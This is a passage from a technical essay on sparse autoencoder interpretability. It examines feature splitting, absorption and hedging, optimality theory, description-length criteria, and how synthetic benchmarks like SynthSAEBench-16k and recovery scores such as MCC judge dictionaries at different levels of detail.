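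The likely reason is that the extra latents reconstruct noise. The squared length of a sample averages 104, of which 100 comes from the noise. The two-latent dictionary can only reconstruct the component along the line between the two centres, which accounts for at most 5 of the 104. A thousand random directions cover the other 99 dimensions as well, and a few of them roughly align with any given sample. Each latent fires on a small, arbitrary part of one cloud. This looks much like the position latents in GPT-2, except that here the builder knows the smaller groups are meaningless.

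The toy data don't explain everything about the real split. The noise has no preferred directions, so two training runs would have no reason to divide a cloud the same way. But the position latents agreed to some extent across runs, which suggests they partly follow real structure in the activations, though nobody has worked out what that structure is. Random directions can also do well on real models. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting points.

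### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies what the training objective implies regardless of the data. The theory covers dictionaries with an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1 and no negative latent values. It ignores the encoder's limits by assuming that every activation gets the best possible code, though real autoencoders fall somewhat short of this.

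Dorrell derives a condition that the latents must satisfy if no small change to them can lower the loss. For two latents $d$ and $j$ that are sometimes both silent, it requires that

$$1 - \cos(w_d, w_j) \;\le\; \max_{a:\, f_d(a) = 0} \frac{f_j(a)}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}.$$

Here $w_d$ and $w_j$ are the decoder directions of latents $d$ and $j$, and $f_d(a)$ and $f_j(a)$ are their values on activation $a$. The left side is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. The right side is the highest value that latent $j$ reaches while latent $d$ is inactive, relative to $j$'s average over all inputs.

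Let $d$ be a "dog" latent and $j$ a "golden retriever" latent that fires only on dogs. Whenever $d$ does not fire, neither does $j$, so the right side is 0 and the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general latent and a special case that fires only when the general one does.

Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed. If the breed latents are perpendicular, never fire together, and each fire at a constant strength on 5% of inputs, the left side is 1 and the right side is 20. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent but stops it firing on golden retrievers, so it effectively means "any other dog". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting.

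Independent features that are each usually absent satisfy the condition easily, because one can take its full range of values while the other is absent. Separate latents for them can be stable under training at a given width, even if a wider dictionary of combinations would have a lower loss. Strict hierarchies are unstable at every width, so the absence of a general "dog" latent from a dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks a general representation of dogs.

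Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 24,576 latents. About 3,700 of them fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gave 14 million ordered pairs, and none broke the condition on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the dictionary to activations it wasn't trained on, with 22 violating pairs two layers earlier in the model and 146 four layers earlier. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was.

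The pairwise test is easy to pass, since a single token on which the special case fires alone can be enough. The theory therefore rules out only perfect nesting and allows the feature families that O'Neill and colleagues found, in which a general latent and more specific ones coexist in one dictionary.

### How far splitting can go

The same theory implies that, if width were unlimited, splitting would end in an optimal dictionary with only one active latent per activation. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on one activation, a single latent pointing at that activation would reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. Activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant vector can share a latent, so the number of latents needed depends on how many such directions, or rays, the data contain.

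The coloured-shapes example has nine rays, so splitting would stop at nine latents. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional data shaped like a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. But if colour and shape vary independently in strength, every ratio between them gives a new ray. In the two-cloud data, practically every sample lies on its own ray, so splitting has no natural stopping point.

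The penalty can stop the process earlier. Writing the penalty weight as $2\lambda$, Dorrell shows that extra latents cannot lower the loss of a locally optimal dictionary once

$$\max_a \|a - \hat{a}\| \le \lambda.$$

A heavier sparsity penalty makes this condition easier to satisfy, because the dictionary can leave larger errors uncorrected. So although the penalty drives splitting, raising it can make splitting end at fewer latents.

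This conflicts less than it seems to with Anders and colleagues' prediction for large sets of features. Their prediction is for dictionaries too small to hold every combination, while Dorrell's limit assumes there is always room for another latent. Real dictionaries lie somewhere in between, and neither result gives the width at which most latents should start to represent combinations.

Changing the objective also changes the outcome. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a dictionary together with a meta-SAE and penalises every latent whose decoder direction the meta-SAE can reconstruct well. The penalty for latent $i$ is

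$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|w_i - \hat{w}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction $w_i$. A "blue square" latent built from common parts would have a penalty near 1, and a latent unlike any other would have one near 0. This discourages combinations, but the researcher has to choose the weight of the penalty and the value of $\sigma$, which sets how close a reconstruction must be to count.

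### What a split shows

The training objective favours narrow latents, but the distinctions they draw may still be real. Letters and digits in base64 text differ whether or not a dictionary separates them. The "blue square" latent is also accurate, but it is redundant if there are separate latents for colour and shape. The random latents in the two-cloud data do not correspond to any category. Using more, narrower latents lowers the training loss in all three cases, so neither a split nor a lower loss shows which case applies. Other evidence is needed, such as knowledge of how the builder generated the data, an intervention on the model, or a comparison of how much information each description needs.

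Sparse training's bias towards finer latents strengthens premise 1 of the argument against a single planted list more than it strengthens premise 2. Dictionaries of different widths will probably differ in detail even on fixed data, but some of the finer ones may only be dividing up noise. The bias also means that a low recovery score can occur even when training has worked. If a builder plants three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations does better on the training objective than one with the six planted directions, but it matches those directions less well.

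## When a coarser or finer description is valid

Premise 2 is that more than one description of the same activations can be correct. Whether this is true depends on what a correct description must do. It might have to reconstruct the activations, be short, detect the concepts it names, or match the units the model computes with. A small hierarchy shows that these four criteria lead to different choices of description.

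### Three descriptions of the same animals

Let $d_A$, $d_D$ and $d_B$ be directions of length 1, all at right angles, that stand for "animal", "dog" and "bird". Every dog and every bird is an animal, and no input contains both a dog and a bird. Three kinds of input are equally frequent:

$$a_1 = d_A, \qquad a_2 = d_A + d_D, \qquad a_3 = d_A + d_B.$$

The input $a_1$ could be a sentence that mentions an animal without giving its kind. We assume that the decoder's constant vector is zero, because otherwise it could supply the "animal" direction, which all three inputs contain.

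Here are three ways to describe these inputs:

- **Planted:** latents for "animal", "dog" and "bird", with the directions $d_A$, $d_D$ and $d_B$. The "animal" latent fires on every input, and the other two on a third of the inputs each.
- **Flattened:** one latent for each kind of input, with directions along $d_A$, $d_A + d_D$ and $d_A + d_B$. Exactly one latent fires on each input.
- **Broad:** a single "animal" latent with the direction $d_A$, which fires on every input.

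The flattened set is a complete case of absorption, since its "animal alone" latent has the same direction as the planted "animal" latent but does not activate on dogs or birds. Sparse training favours the flattened set because it has one active latent per input, compared with an average of 1.67 for the planted set.

### Reconstruction and detection

The planted and flattened sets both reconstruct every input exactly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. The broad latent misses the dog and the bird, which gives an average squared error of 0.67, or 40% of the average squared length of the inputs. A description that leaves out detail can pass a reconstruction test only if the test allows some error, and the amount allowed determines how coarse the description can be.

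Detection tests single latents. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, recall is the share of a concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. The planted and broad "animal" latents fire on every animal. The flattened set's "animal alone" latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of only a third, so its F1 score is 0.5. For dogs, the planted and flattened sets each have a perfect detector, but the broad description has none.

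The flattened set keeps all the information about animals, since an input contains an animal exactly when at least one of the three latents fires. Combining the three therefore gives a perfect detector, but the latent that best matches "animal" misses two animals in three on its own.

### The units a model computes with

Suppose the model's next layer has a neuron that computes $d_A \cdot a$. Its value is 1 on all three inputs, so the model treats "animal" as a single unit, as the planted and broad descriptions do. But another model could have the same activations and three different neurons in its next layer:

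$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((d_A - d_D - d_B)\cdot a\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(d_D \cdot a), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(d_B \cdot a).$$

Exactly one of these neurons is active on each input, and the flattened set describes this model better. The activations are identical in the two models, so only their weights, or experiments that intervene on them, can show which description matches.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three ways of comparing latents: by decoder direction, by when and how strongly they fire, and by their effect on the model's output. To compare the firing of latents $j$ and $k$, they use

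$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}},$$

which is 1 when the two values are always proportional and 0 when the latents never fire together. They prove that two latents can have a score of 1 for direction and 0 for firing, or the reverse, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly.

The animal latents show a milder form of this. The planted "animal" latent and the flattened "animal alone" latent have the same direction, but their firing similarity is only 0.58. The two "dog" latents always fire together, but the cosine similarity of their directions is 0.71. How similar the effects of the "dog" latents are depends on the rest of the model. They have the same effect if later layers don't respond to the animal direction, but if later layers respond only to that direction, the flattened latent has an effect and the planted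 one has none.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the activations. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the latent values for each input, so with enough data the decoder's share of the total length becomes negligible. The best dictionary is the one with the shortest total description among those whose error is below a chosen limit. Ayonrinde and colleagues call it an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle.

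They add a requirement called independent additivity: one must be able to understand each latent without knowing the values of the others. The cost of a set of latents is then the sum of their separate costs. For a latent that is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on with probability $p$, the cost is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, and it approaches zero as the latent becomes very rare or almost constant.

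Ayonrinde and colleagues use the formula to decide when a combination of two features deserves its own latent. Let features A and B occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and together with probability $p_{AB}$. Two separate latents cost

$$H(p_A) + H(p_B).$$

The alternative is a split into three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B". It reconstructs the inputs equally well and costs

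$$H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}).$$

The split always lowers L0, by $p_{AB}$, so sparsity alone favours it however rarely A and B occur together, but it doesn't always shorten the description. When A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, separate latents take 0.938 bits. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs and the split takes 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 5%, the split takes only 0.859 bits. The two descriptions are equally long when the correlation between A and B is about 0.16. By the criterion of description length, a latent for a combination is justified when its parts occur together often enough.

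For real dictionaries, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a rougher upper bound,

$$\text{bits per input} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary width and $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of each active latent. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activation values takes 5,376. At the opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They give its cost as 13,993 bits, but this comes from multiplying the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. The correct figure is about 2,006, which is still more than the ordinary dictionary needs. The comparison is somewhat generous to the ordinary dictionary, which explains only 93% of the variance.

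They also trained dictionaries of different widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents represented pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because strokes are a sensible level of detail and nobody specified them in advance.

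### Applying description length to the animals

If every input contains an animal, the planted "animal" latent takes no bits to encode because it is always on. The planted set then takes $2H(1/3)$, or 1.84 bits per input, and the flattened set takes $3H(1/3)$, or 2.75 bits. If animals appear in only a share $q$ of inputs, still divided equally among the three kinds, the planted set takes $H(q) + 2H(q/3)$ bits and the flattened set takes $3H(q/3)$. The flattened set takes fewer bits whenever $q$ is below three quarters. Adding sentences about other subjects can therefore change which description of the animals is shorter.

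| | Planted | Flattened | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on animal inputs | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bits per input, animals on every input | 1.84 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Bits per input, animals on 30% of inputs | 1.82 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Animals on which the best "animal" latent fires | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Has a latent that detects dogs | Yes | Yes | No |

The number of bits also depends on the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a hierarchy in which the sender first states whether an input contains an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. They show that this always takes fewer bits than separate latents for "bird" and "generic animal". For the three kinds of input above, a code could also use the fact that dogs and birds never occur together. The planted and flattened sets would then take the same number of bits, 1.58 when every input contains an animal, because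 each set determines the other. The difference between them in the table comes entirely from coding each latent separately. Separate coding is reasonable if people are to interpret latents one at a time, but the data don't require it.

The broad latent has the shortest description because it leaves out the most, so it can win only if the error limit allows it. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a penalty on active latents makes such an omission worthwhile. It compares representing several active children, such as several kinds of fruit in one sentence, by their shared parent direction or by separate latents. The shared direction becomes cheaper once the penalty weight exceeds

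$$\lambda_c = \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1},$$

with $\alpha$ for the size of the part specific to each child and $k$ for how many children are active at once. One can recover this formula by charging $\lambda$ per active latent and $\alpha^2$ per omitted child, so that the shared direction costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$ and the separate latents cost $k\lambda$. With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.5 for three. With only one active child there is no threshold, because a latent for the child replaces the parent latent without adding to the count. Dogs and birds never occur together, so this penalty would never favour the broad latent over the flattened set. *HiPACE* uses the word "absorption" for the shared parent direction, which is nearly the opposite of its usual meaning.

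### Absorption in a language model

In the animal example, we know which inputs contain an animal and can see that a latent misses some of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for the same failure in a real model, using the first letter of each word as the known property. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation values.

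The probes served as a baseline for judging the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the same model. Each autoencoder has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No autoencoder had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did. The latents were precise but missed many words when L0 was low, and raising L0 reduced the misses but led to more mistakes.

One latent in the model's layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", although a probe for words starting with S classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with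 S" direction as the main latent does.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the general "starts with S" direction, which the dictionary had stored in the "short" latent.

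To count such cases automatically, they used four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one and add another whenever it raises the F1 score of a combined classifier by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much each remaining latent affects the model's answer on those words.
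4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Every autoencoder they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on two other small models. The rate rose with dictionary width and fell as L0 increased. The highest average rates were about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues.

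The count probably misses many cases. It excludes words on which the main latent fires weakly or on which two latents share the absorbed direction, and it stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. However, Shi and colleagues point out that Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate the false positive rate. Chanin and colleagues report similar results across a fairly wide range of thresholds. A bigger limitation is that first letters are an unusual property. Wide dictionaries have many latents for individual words, and every word has a first letter to absorb, so the rates may not carry over to concepts such as "animal".

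Chanin and colleagues confirmed on toy data that the hierarchy caused the absorption. They planted four perpendicular features and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latents for those two showed absorption and the other two latents stayed correct.

They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss, using a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). When a child feature and its parent are both present, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's decoder direction becomes $d_{\text{child}} + \delta\, d_{\text{parent}}$. The reconstruction stays exact, while the average L1 penalty is

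$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent only}},$$

which falls as $\delta$ increases. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which by itself lowers the penalty. But the conclusion holds without this. If the direction keeps its length of 1, the penalty when both features are present is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily to the 1.41 of the golden retriever example.

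Absorption can also be partial. In another toy experiment, the parent's strength varied a little. The parent's latent then fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. This weak firing corrected for the variation, which the child's latent could not do alone. Partial absorption is harder to describe as a change of level, because whether the latent fires depends on the parent's strength as well as on which features are present.

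### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries widen, but narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) found that when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, its latents mix in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

The broad description of the animals shows why it happens. A single latent along $d_A$ has an average squared error of 0.67. A latent along

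$$d_A + 0.37\,d_D + 0.37\,d_B,$$

with the best strength for each input, has an error of 0.42, the lowest that one latent can achieve. It reconstructs every dog as an animal that is partly dog and partly bird, which is wrong but closer on average than leaving both out. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent autoencoders on two perpendicular features to find out when hedging occurs:

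- When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. The decoder's constant vector picked up some of the other.
- When one feature could occur only with the other, the latent mixed in the child at about a quarter of the parent's weight. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixture never made the latent fire more often.
- When the features were positively correlated without a strict hierarchy, a weak penalty led to mixing and a strong one prevented it.
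- When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference.

Giving the autoencoder a second latent solved the problem in both cases that lacked a strict hierarchy, but it leads to absorption when the hierarchy is strict. Dorrell's theory also implies that a clean broad latent is unstable. If Labradors are always dogs and a dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for "Labrador", an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the Labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles.

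To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained parts of the new features, training with the additions should remove those parts. They therefore measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement along random directions. They used the decoder because absorption mostly changes when a general latent fires and not its direction, while hedging changes both.

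On Gemma 2 2B, they tried dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest had some. L0 affected hedging much less than width did. In one case they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to represent style sheets linked from web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking style sheets and other files. This change fits a parent latent that had been hedging towards a child.

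These measurements show that the directions in a narrow dictionary depend on what the dictionary leaves out, but not that every such direction is a mistake. The average of the three animal inputs is $d_A + \tfrac13 d_D + \tfrac13 d_B$, which points almost exactly the same way as the hedged latent. One could reasonably call that latent a description of the typical animal, and it still fires on every animal. This reading holds only when the mixed-in features belong to the broader category, so it doesn't apply to a "dog" latent that subtracts some "bird" because the two rarely occur together.

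### Is absorption an error?

Most researchers who build sparse autoencoders treat absorption as a fault. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it as systematic "blind spots" in a general latent. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) connects it to partial minima, which are solutions that training can't improve by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. In its example with four dog breeds, one latent covers Border Collies and another covers the other three. The theory shows that hierarchies naturally produce such solutions, which helps explain why careful training doesn't remove them.

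A partial minimum can also be the best solution available, so that result does not make absorption an error. In the proof from *A is for Absorption*, the absorbing dictionary has a lower loss than the planted one, so calling it wrong requires a criterion other than the training objective. On Dorrell's account, the general latent now means "any other", a kind of category people often use. A survey that offers "dog", "bird" and "other animal" describes pets correctly, even though dog owners don't tick "other animal".

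The flattened set is equally correct if we label its latents by when they fire. On this view, part of the fault lies in calling the "animal alone" latent "animal", rather than in the dictionary. Researchers can easily make this mistake because they often name latents after the inputs that activate them most strongly, and those inputs don't show where a latent doesn't fire.

A better label is not always practical, though. Chanin and colleagues describe another dictionary in which "starts with L" split into one latent for capital letters and one for lower case. They don't consider this a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and together they cover the concept. But an accurate label for the "starts with S" latent would have to list as exceptions *short* and any other words whose own latents have taken over the direction. That list could be long, and it depends on which words happened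 to get a latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't include the length of these labels when they calculate description length, so their measure can make absorption look simpler than it is for a person trying to understand the dictionary.

The best evidence that absorption can be a real error is the experiment on "short". Removing the general "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent eliminated the latent's effect. If the model had stored the first letter of that word separately, most of the effect should have remained. The model evidently uses one direction for "short" and for other words starting with S, and the dictionary divides that direction between latents in a way the model does not. This is the kind of evidence needed to tell an error from a change of level, but it covers only one latent and one task, and the direction came from a probe trained on human labels. Shi and colleagues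 note that the broader absorption rates also measure agreement with such probes and not with the model's own units.

Premise 2 is therefore true of reconstruction, since the planted and flattened sets both reconstruct the data exactly. It can also be true of detection when the finer latents have clear labels and together cover the broader concept, as with capital and lower-case L. It is much weaker if a correct description has to match the units that the model computes with. If the model reads "animal" as one direction, we have a reason to prefer the planted set, however well the flattened one reconstructs the data.

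## How planted testbeds are built and what their scores reward

A language model's later layers use its activations, so an experiment can show whether the model represents "animal" as one direction. Synthetic activations have no later layers to test, so the planted set of animal latents is the right answer only because the testbed's builder chose it. How much this distorts a comparison of methods depends on what builders plant (premise 3) and on how much each score falls when a dictionary describes the same data differently (premise 4).

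### Trees of planted features

The standard data set in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is called SynthSAEBench-16k. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a blog post by the benchmark's developers, explains that they made it difficult on purpose by including hierarchy, correlation and superposition. The generator works as follows:

1. It starts from 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions and pushes them apart for 100 optimisation steps. They cannot all be at right angles. Ignoring sign, the average direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.
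2. Each feature gets a firing rate, from 40% of samples for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. As with words in a language, a few features are common and most are rare.
3. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root with four children, and the branching repeats twice more, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.
4. For every sample, the generator draws a normally distributed number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold that depends on its firing rate. The numbers share 25 weak common influences, so some features occur together more often than chance would predict.
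5. Every feature that is on gets a random strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
6. The rules of the trees then switch some features off and rescale others.
7. The activation is the sum of the remaining directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector of length 0.5.

The tree rules in step 6 create the hierarchy. A child can be active only if its parent is. Siblings exclude one another, so if several are active, the generator keeps one at random. Finally, the generator divides the parent's strength in the sample by its average strength and multiplies the child's strength by the result. If "animal" is unusually strong in a sample, "dog" will tend to be strong too.

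Without a correction, these rules would make specific features too rare. Suppose animals should appear in 40% of samples and dogs in 10%. If the generator switched "dog" on in 10% of samples regardless of its parent, "dog" would stay active in only 4%. The generator therefore switches it on in 25% of samples, plus slightly more to make up for losses to siblings.

On average, 34 features are active in a sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features. The trees fill up from the top in order of frequency, so every general feature is more common than its special cases, and the 4,096 most common features include the upper levels of every tree but only part of the lowest:

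| Place in the trees | Planted features | Among the 4,096 most common |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 128 |
| Children | 512 | 512 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 1,408 |
| In no tree | 5,504 | 0 |

### Several levels of detail, one accepted code

Because siblings exclude one another, the active features of a tree always form a single path from the root downwards. A sample might activate "animal", "dog", "retriever" and "golden retriever", so its planted code has four active features. A flattened dictionary would instead have one latent for each feature where a path can end. It would also need 85 latents per tree, but only one would be active at a time.

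If every feature had a fixed strength, the flattened dictionary would reconstruct the trees exactly. Strengths vary in SynthSAEBench-16k, but a child's strength follows its parent's, so the features on a path keep nearly the same proportions from one sample to the next. A child's own random variation is typically about 0.6, compared with an average strength of 4 to 5. The flattened dictionary would therefore reconstruct the trees almost exactly, with fewer active latents than the planted one.

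So although the data set has four levels of detail, each sample has only one correct code. Latents at every level can be correct, but a "dog" latent is fully correct only if it excludes the "animal" direction, which a separate latent must represent. This is the most reasonable form of premise 3, in which the builder plants both general and specific features but still decides how each activation divides among them.

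### Planted features without structure

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much simpler generator. It has 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and each feature is on or off independently of the others. In one version, every feature fires on 0.625% of samples. In the other, the rates range from about 6% down to 3 in a million. Both versions have about 20 active features per sample. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of planted features and the number active per sample.

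This generator has no hierarchy, so latents have no broader categories to represent. A latent could represent a combination of features, but there are about five million pairs, and in the equal-rate version each pair occurs together on about 0.004% of samples, so a dictionary of 3,200 latents would not benefit from representing them. A low score on this testbed is therefore much harder to explain as a difference in level of detail.

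Low scores were still common. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs. When all features were equally frequent, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features, and one of these three found 3 of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the planted features could be learned from the data. When the features' frequencies varied, the same three designs explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

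These results count against the argument that low scores usually reflect granularity. In the equal-rate version, the missing directions were no rarer or more specific than the others, and the dictionaries did not learn coarser features in their place. The task was unusually hard, though, because it had so many directions in so few dimensions. The average direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, more than twice the figure for SynthSAEBench-16k. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to real language model activations, and they attribute the advantage to the simplified setting.

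### The recovery scores

Let a dictionary have $L$ latents with decoder directions $w_j$, and let the builder have planted $N$ features with directions $d_i$. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it from independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals. It pairs latents with planted features, using each at most once, and averages the similarity of the pairs:

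$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)}\;\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(w_j, d_i)|.$$

Here $M$ is any such one-to-one matching. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the matching with the highest total. The sum has one term for each entry in the shorter list, so the score is the total divided by that list's length.

Random directions score above zero on MCC because some happen to be close to planted ones. On SynthSAEBench-16k, they would score about 0.15. This baseline is much higher in spaces with few dimensions. Song and colleagues planted 16 directions in 8 dimensions and reported an MCC of 0.97 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.63 for one with an L1 penalty. By a rough estimate, random directions would score about 0.6 in that setup, so the L1 autoencoder may have recovered very little.

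Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add two scores that do not force a one-to-one matching. Each latent $j$ gets the planted feature whose direction is closest to its own:

$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i |\cos(w_j, d_i)|.$$

Uniqueness is the number of different features matched in this way, divided by the number of latents. It is 1 if no two latents are matched to the same feature. Best-match F1 treats each latent as a detector of its matched feature, calculates the F1 score from when the two are active, and averages over the latents. It is the only one of these scores that uses when the latents fire as well as their directions.

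Korznikov and colleagues start from the planted features instead. For each one, they find the latent with the most similar direction, and they use a cosine similarity of 0.8 as a threshold for recovery:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\big\{\,i : \max_j \cos(w_j, d_i) > 0.8\,\big\}\Big|.$$

One latent can be the nearest match for several planted features. The score drops whenever a planted feature has no similar latent, but latents that match no feature don't lower it.

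### Scoring the three descriptions of the animals

The animal example had three equally frequent inputs, $d_A$, $d_A + d_D$ and $d_A + d_B$. The planted, flattened and broad descriptions all have known directions, so we can work out every score by hand. The broad description appears twice below, once as a clean "animal" latent and once as the hedged latent that reconstructs the inputs best.

| | Planted | Flattened | Broad, clean | Broad, hedged |
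|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length left unexplained | 0% | 0% | 40% | 25% |
| MCC | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Uniqueness | 1 | 1 or 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-match F1 | 1 | 0.83 or 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of features above 0.8 | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

For the flattened set, the best matching pairs "animal alone" with $d_A$ at a similarity of 1 and the other two latents with $d_D$ and $d_B$ at 0.71 each, for an average of 0.80. The hedged latent is matched only with $d_A$, at a similarity of 0.89. MCC therefore ranks the hedged latent above the flattened set, even though the flattened set reconstructs every input exactly, while the hedged latent leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained and does not distinguish dogs from birds. This is a clear case of premise 4, because the flattened set's score drops although it retains all the information.

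The clean "animal" latent gets a perfect MCC even though it misses the dog and bird features, because the score divides by the number of latents, which is 1. Dividing by the number of planted features, which is 3, would give the clean latent 0.33 and the hedged one 0.30. MCC can therefore be too high for narrow dictionaries, and it is safest to use it only to compare dictionaries of the same width.

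Two entries for the flattened set depend on a tie. Its "dog" latent points halfway between $d_A$ and $d_D$, so either could count as the closest feature. If the latent is matched to "dog", it is a perfect detector with an F1 of 1. If it is matched to "animal", it finds only a third of the animals and gets 0.5. The "animal alone" latent also finds only a third of the animals, so it gets 0.5 either way. The average is therefore 0.83 or 0.5.

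On SynthSAEBench-16k, the tie would usually go to the parent, which is the wrong match. A parent is more common than its children and so has a slightly higher average strength. A latent that carries both directions in those proportions is therefore closer to the parent's direction. Such a latent might fire on every dog and nothing else, but the score would compare it with "animal" and penalise it for not firing on birds.

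Flattening also lowers scores more as depth increases. If all features have the same strength and are at right angles, a latent for a path of $m$ features has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{m}$ with each of them: 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. Most features in a tree are at the bottom, so a flattened copy of a whole 85-feature tree would have an MCC of only 0.53. Only the root would pass the 0.8 threshold, so the dictionary would be scored as recovering about 1% of the features even though it reconstructs the tree perfectly.

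### Splits, combinations and false alarms

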